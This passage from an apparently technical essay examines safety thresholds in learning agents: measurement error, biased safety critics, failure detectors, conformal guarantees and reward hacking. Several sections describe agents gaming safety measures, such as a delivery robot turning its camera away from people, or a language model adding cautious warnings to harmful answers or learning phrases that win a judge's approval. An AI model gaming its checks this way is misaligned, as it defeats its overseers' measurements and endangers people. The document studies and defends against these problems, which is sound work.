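If setting the threshold too low is as bad as setting it too high, it belongs in the middle of the range, at 0.9945. If setting it too low is nine times as bad, it belongs nine tenths of the way up, at 0.9981. For the robot with an adjustable speed, the higher threshold lowers earnings from about 23 to 14 per run.

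To choose $a$ and $b$, the designer has to decide how much safety is worth in earnings, a judgement that a gate seemed to make unnecessary. But the designer makes this judgement only once, so even if pay later rises tenfold, the threshold stays the same until someone decides to change it.

The calculation assumes that the safety measure is accurate and that a stricter setting produces a safer agent. The second assumption doesn't always hold, since suppressing the Ant robot's task more strongly failed to make the robot safer.

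An owner also notices sooner when the threshold is too high, usually within days, because the robot earns little. When the threshold is too low, the robot earns well and looks like a success. If the true accident rate is 2 per cent instead of the intended 1 per cent, the operator needs about 800 runs to detect the difference by ordinary statistical standards, and by then the robot has hit about 16 people. A designer who is unsure should therefore start with a strict threshold on real streets and relax it as safe runs accumulate, even if the robot learned in a simulator with a threshold that started low and rose.

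## Errors in the safety measurement and gaming of the gate

A robot can be dangerous even if its threshold is set perfectly, because the gate responds to measured safety, which can differ from actual safety. Suppose the delivery robot's gate is open whenever the measured distance to the nearest person is at least 1 metre. If the sensor doesn't detect people behind parked cars, the gate stays open as the robot drives towards them. Ordinary measurement errors also do more harm than their size suggests, because an agent that chooses among many actions tends to pick one that looks safer than it is.

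### Fifty chances to be wrong

Suppose the robot considers several ways of passing a pedestrian. Each has a true clearance of 0.90 metres, and the gate requires an estimated clearance of at least 1.00 metre. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres. A given action passes wrongly only if its error exceeds two standard deviations, which happens 2.3 per cent of the time. With 50 actions to choose from, the probability that at least one passes is

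$$1 - (1 - 0.0228)^{50} \approx 0.68.$$

The sensor is as accurate as before, but the largest of 50 estimates averages 1.01 metres, and the gate lets through exactly the actions with the largest errors. Raising the threshold to 1.05 metres greatly reduces this problem, but it can also block safe actions.

| Threshold | At least one of 50 unsafe actions passes | A safe action with 1.05 m of clearance passes | A safe action with 1.10 m of clearance passes |
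|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 68% | 84% | 98% |
| 1.05 m | 6.5% | 50% | 84% |

On a narrow pavement where the best route leaves 1.05 metres of clearance, a robot with the stricter 1.05-metre threshold rejects that route half the time. The margin also has to grow with the number of options, because with 1,000 unsafe actions, at least one passes that threshold 74 per cent of the time.

A margin sized for random errors doesn't cover an error that affects every reading. If a badly mounted sensor adds 10 centimetres to each reading, about 16 per cent of the unsafe actions pass even when the gate's threshold is 1.05 metres.

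### Why safety critics underestimate danger

A safety critic underestimates costs for the same reason that Q-learning overestimates values. The agent picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, and that estimate tends to be too low. Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 10, and the critic independently estimates each at 8 or 12 with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates averages 9. This error then enters the estimate for the previous state, and then those for earlier states.

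In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the critics' cost estimates in two standard constrained-learning algorithms with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already reported severe underestimation in another algorithm, which also did poorly at staying within its cost limit.

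Gao and colleagues' remedy stores recent unsafe states in a memory and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them. This reduced violations substantially, with reward similar to or better than that of the comparison methods. They also tried replacing the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three lowered the reward, and 5 led to more violations than 3. A constant raises the estimates for safe and dangerous actions alike, so it doesn't help the agent tell them apart. The memory does help, but it contains only dangers the agent has already met. Where such experience is too expensive, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records.

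### How well detectors work

Much of the recent work on detectors involves robot arms that handle objects. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate task progress from camera images. Its gate hands control to an expert if progress drops sharply over a short period or stalls over a longer one.

The table gives the range of balanced accuracy over four simulated tasks, with a time limit of 40 seconds per run. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. False alarms count only through this average, but a balanced accuracy of 0.95 still means that at most 10 per cent of successful runs trigger an alarm.

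| Balanced accuracy | Average alarm time in failed runs | Highest possible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7 to 9 seconds | 40% |
| 0.95 | 12 to 18 seconds | 10% |

The gate reached at least 0.96 on every task, the best result of the six methods compared, but higher accuracy required a longer wait. The alarm times are measured from the start of the episode, so they don't show how long after each failure the alarm came. In the version that Li and colleagues used for further training, the check for stalled progress needs about 11 seconds of images. They describe their method as "reactive rather than preemptive" and less suitable where risks are high. An alarm after the failure is too late for a delivery robot that has to start braking 2 metres before it reaches a person.

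Detectors can also do worse on new tasks. Li and colleagues found that settings chosen on three tasks usually worked on another, but in one case balanced accuracy fell by 11 percentage points.

Failure alarms are hard to time, partly because of how developers label the training data. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, point out that earlier detectors raise alarms too early or too late because they treat every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the normal beginning. Ma and colleagues labelled individual moments instead. On unfamiliar tasks, the better version of their detector ranked a failing moment above a normal one 90.5 per cent of the time for one robot policy and 85.8 per cent for another. For a third policy, OpenVLA, it did so only 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

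Even good detectors produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 1 run in 100 fails, and a detector catches 95 per cent of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Then only about one alarm in six is real. Each of the others closes the gate on a safe run, which tempts the operator to make the detector less sensitive.

These detectors detect task failure. A robot arm that swings past someone's head and then completes its job counts as a success, so a safety gate would need a detector trained to recognize danger.

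### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction sets a detector's threshold so that its error rate has a guaranteed limit. For example, a developer might record the highest danger score in each of 99 successful runs and set the alarm to sound above the 95th score from the bottom. If a new successful run resembles the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The top five places trigger a false alarm, so the probability of one is 5 per cent. With only ten recorded runs, the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 11.

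In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) combined two warning signals, unfamiliar camera images and wide scatter in the policy's proposed actions. They calibrated the thresholds on successful runs and tested several rules on five tasks.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Constant | 59% | 87% |
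| Both signals are high | Varies during the run | 91% | 65% |
| Either signal is high | Constant | 93% | 43% |
| Either signal is high | Varies during the run | 100% | 5% |

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. It covers the rule that caught 59 per cent of failures but not the one that caught 91 per cent. The covered rule still gave false alarms in 13 per cent of successful runs, above the permitted rates of 1 to 10 per cent. This is probably because the tests included altered objects and scenes, which the guarantee excludes. Where a failure could endanger people, Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm if either signal is triggered.

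A safety gate needs a limit on how much an estimate can overstate a state's safety. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) calibrates this error by comparing a learned safety value with the true one. For the delivery robot, a developer could measure how much the sensor overstates the clearance in each of 99 trials, then subtract the 95th-smallest overstatement from every later estimate.

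The guarantee requires calibration runs and later runs to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists reasons this rarely holds on real robots: successive measurements depend on each other, hardware wears out and sensors drift.

Training breaks the assumption too, because a new policy takes the robot into different situations. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) therefore widens the safety margin in proportion to the change in policy. If a full change of policy could add at most 0.5 metres to the prediction error, an update one tenth as large adds 0.05 metres to the margin. This method requires a known limit on how strongly people react to the robot. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026),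 updating the margins also changes how the robots behave, which may invalidate the guarantee behind those margins.

Choosing the most profitable policy that still looks safe causes a further problem. As Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, explain, this choice favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate, just as the robot favours manoeuvres with lucky errors. Their method starts from a safe policy $\pi_0$ and limits how much more often a new policy $\pi$ may take any action $a$ in situation $x$:

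$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi(a \mid x),\; \beta\, \pi_0(a \mid x)\big).$$

If the safe policy hurries 1 per cent of the time and the new one hurries 50 per cent of the time, a cap of $\beta$ = 5 reduces hurrying to about 9 per cent after rescaling. The method raises $\beta$ step by step, estimates the risk at each step from the safe policy's records, and stops before the first value whose estimated risk exceeds the limit. It therefore can't choose a riskier setting because of a lucky estimate if a more cautious setting has already failed.

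The average loss then stays below the limit plus an allowance for how much a single record could change $\beta$. The proof assumes that the starting policy is safe, that the agent can calculate how likely each policy is to take each action, and that the mix of situations stays the same. In practice, Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights that the proof requires.

In a test modelled on molecule design, more than 80 per cent of an uncontrolled policy's proposals broke the constraint. The method kept violations under control, and violation limits above 60 per cent slightly improved the designs, probably because the policy wasted fewer trials. Limits that loose are acceptable when a violation means a failed molecule, but not when it means a collision. Prinster and colleagues also stress that they control risk only on average. A robot that crashes on half its visits to a rare icy hill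 could therefore still meet the limit.

### Raising the measure without making anyone safer

The errors in the example with 50 manoeuvres are random, but many real errors are repeatable. If a safety score is always too high for a certain behaviour, training can find and reinforce that behaviour.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied a simple case in which a language model writes *n* answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. They built a reward model that ranked 60,000 answers correctly except for the top 5 per cent, where higher scores meant worse answers. When *n* is 50, the chosen answer comes from that top 5 per cent 92 per cent of the time. As *n* grew, the chosen answer's score kept rising, but its true quality rose at first and then fell.

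Under certain conditions, true quality provably has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. It may rise and then fall, but it may also rise throughout or fall from the start. The rise and fall also occurred with some reward models trained on imperfect preference data.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem to compression. A score reduces many qualities to one number, so very different behaviours can receive the same score, and the agent learns whichever is easiest. They distinguish four levels of exploitation, which for a safety gate could look like this:

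- Surface features: a language model adds warnings and a cautious tone to an answer that is still harmful.
- Shortcuts: the model guesses that a request is dangerous and invents the reasoning.
- The evaluator: the model learns which phrases make an automated judge approve an answer.
- The environment: the delivery robot turns its camera away from people, so the measured distance goes up.

Strict priority gives a robot more reason to game its safety measurement. Suppose turning the camera away raises measured safety by 0.001 and costs 30 in earnings. Under a weighted sum that multiplies safety by 1,000, the robot would gain 1 and lose 30, so it leaves the camera alone. Under strict priority it turns the camera away, because any rise in measured safety outranks any loss of earnings. A robot that prioritizes safety only up to a threshold does the same while its measured safety is below that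 threshold.

Verma's gate made a search agent's lower-ranked rewards depend on correctness, which stopped the agent from gaming them. The top-ranked reward has no such protection because no higher tier checks it. When safety is ranked highest, the safety measure therefore needs outside checking more than any other.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) defines safety hacking in language models as a case where the chosen output passes a learned safety test but violates the true constraint. Declining to answer doesn't count as safety hacking under this definition.

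*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes an experiment that measures this exactly. An ordered list of rules determines the correct decision, allow or block, for each of 124,416 possible requests. The model trains on a deliberately damaged checker while an exact one scores the same answers. Before training, an audit measures the size and direction of the damaged checker's errors. The direction matters for a gate because wrong approvals give the agent something to exploit, while wrong blocks mostly reduce its reward.

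### Does a threshold limit the pressure?

Once the safety measure reaches its threshold, the agent gains nothing by raising it further, so a gate should give less reason for gaming than a reward that always pays for a higher score. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses this principle to train image generators. A detector for a known exploit can only veto reward:

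$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0),$$

where $z$ is the preference reward and $v$ is 1 if a detector finds an exploit. An image with a reward of 0.8 drops to 0 if it contains an exploit, and one at −0.3 stays there. Avoiding the exploit earns no bonus, so the detector doesn't become a new target.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers theoretical support for limiting optimisation pressure in general. It proves that an imperfect reward can still improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, but that a sufficiently capable agent maximising the same reward causes catastrophe. A safety threshold, however, limits only how far the agent pursues the safety measure, not its capabilities or its pursuit of task reward.

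Task reward alone can lead a robot to game the gate. Suppose the robot's 50 unsafe manoeuvres each earn a reward of 100, and it also has a safe one with 1.20 metres of clearance that earns 40. A robot that maximises estimated clearance almost always picks the safe one. A robot that maximises reward among manoeuvres with an estimated clearance of at least 1.00 metre picks an unsafe one whenever any of them passes, which is 68 per cent of the time. Here the threshold makes the robot more dangerous than maximising the noisy estimate would, because all passing manoeuvres count as equally safe and the unsafe ones earn more reward.

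The veto has the same limit. An image generator still earns more for an exploit that the detectors miss.

The reply also fails for an agent that is still below the threshold, because every increase in the measure counts toward its reward there. If the agent can't reach the threshold without gaming the measure, a trick may be the only way to open the gate. Some tricks also work at any threshold. For example, when no people are in the robot's view, its measured clearance is the highest value the sensor can report.

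Finally, the designer has to set the threshold where the measure is still reliable. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance at what point pursuing a proxy becomes harmful. Khalaf and colleagues find that point for their language models, but their method needs samples of the true reward. For a delivery robot, the designer would need data on enough real accidents or near misses to show where the measure goes wrong.

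### Extra measures, uncertainty penalties and held-out tests

A second measure helps most when its errors are independent of the first. If the robot has two sensors and requires both to read at least 1.00 metre, the chance that at least one of the 50 unsafe actions passes falls from 68 to 2.6 per cent. A safe action with 1.05 metres of clearance still passes 71 per cent of the time. Both figures are better than those for one sensor with a threshold of 1.05 metres.

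A second measure helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first, as two cameras do in the same fog and two language-model judges with similar training may. Requiring every measure to approve can also interrupt many successful runs. When Römer and colleagues let either of two signals raise the alarm, even the constant threshold interrupted more than half of them.

An uncertainty penalty makes the gate stricter where estimates are unreliable. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several cost critics and uses their average prediction plus $k$ standard deviations as the cost estimate. Suppose the critics predict an average accident rate of 0.005 on each of two streets, with a standard deviation of 0.001 on a familiar street and 0.004 on a new one. With $k$ = 2, the estimates are 0.007 and 0.013, so only the familiar street passes a limit of 0.01.

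This targets the lucky errors behind the selection problem better than a fixed margin does, but it also rules out some safe policies. It doesn't correct errors that all the critics share. If none of their training data contains cyclists, they may all rate a cycle lane as safe with high confidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead penalises uncertainty about the task reward, and assumes that any safety constraints are already well specified.

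A developer can also train a detector to recognise gaming. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces a language model's reward when a learned auditor flags a suspected exploit. Among high-scoring answers, the original reward barely separated genuine answers from exploits. After gating, genuine answers kept 78 to 82 per cent of their reward, while exploits kept 5 to 7 per cent. Making the gate stricter helped until it began to suppress good behaviour. The auditor is also a learned measure, so a model may eventually find exploits that the auditor misses.

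Held-out tests check a trained policy with evidence not used in training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automated checkers for robots, warns that a checker's accuracy on ordinary behaviour overstates its usefulness for training, because that behaviour did not come from a policy optimised to exploit the checker's mistakes. It proposes scoring each trained policy twice, once with the training checker and once with a panel of checkers not used in its training. A policy that has really improved should score well on both.

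*Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies a similar test to language models during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to questions not used in training. A growing gap between their scores is a warning sign, and so is a growing share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. The stronger judge can also be wrong, so the test may miss errors that both judges make.

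Developers can't replace this evidence by watching the training score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that true performance may start to fall before the measured score stops rising, so a rule for ending training needs a protected source of evidence. That evidence becomes less reliable as developers reuse it to choose between policies. If a developer saves 50 versions of a policy and releases the one with the best held-out safety score, that score is probably too high, for the same reason that the best of 50 clearance estimates was. The released version needs a fresh test, preferably one that counts actual near misses and collisions.
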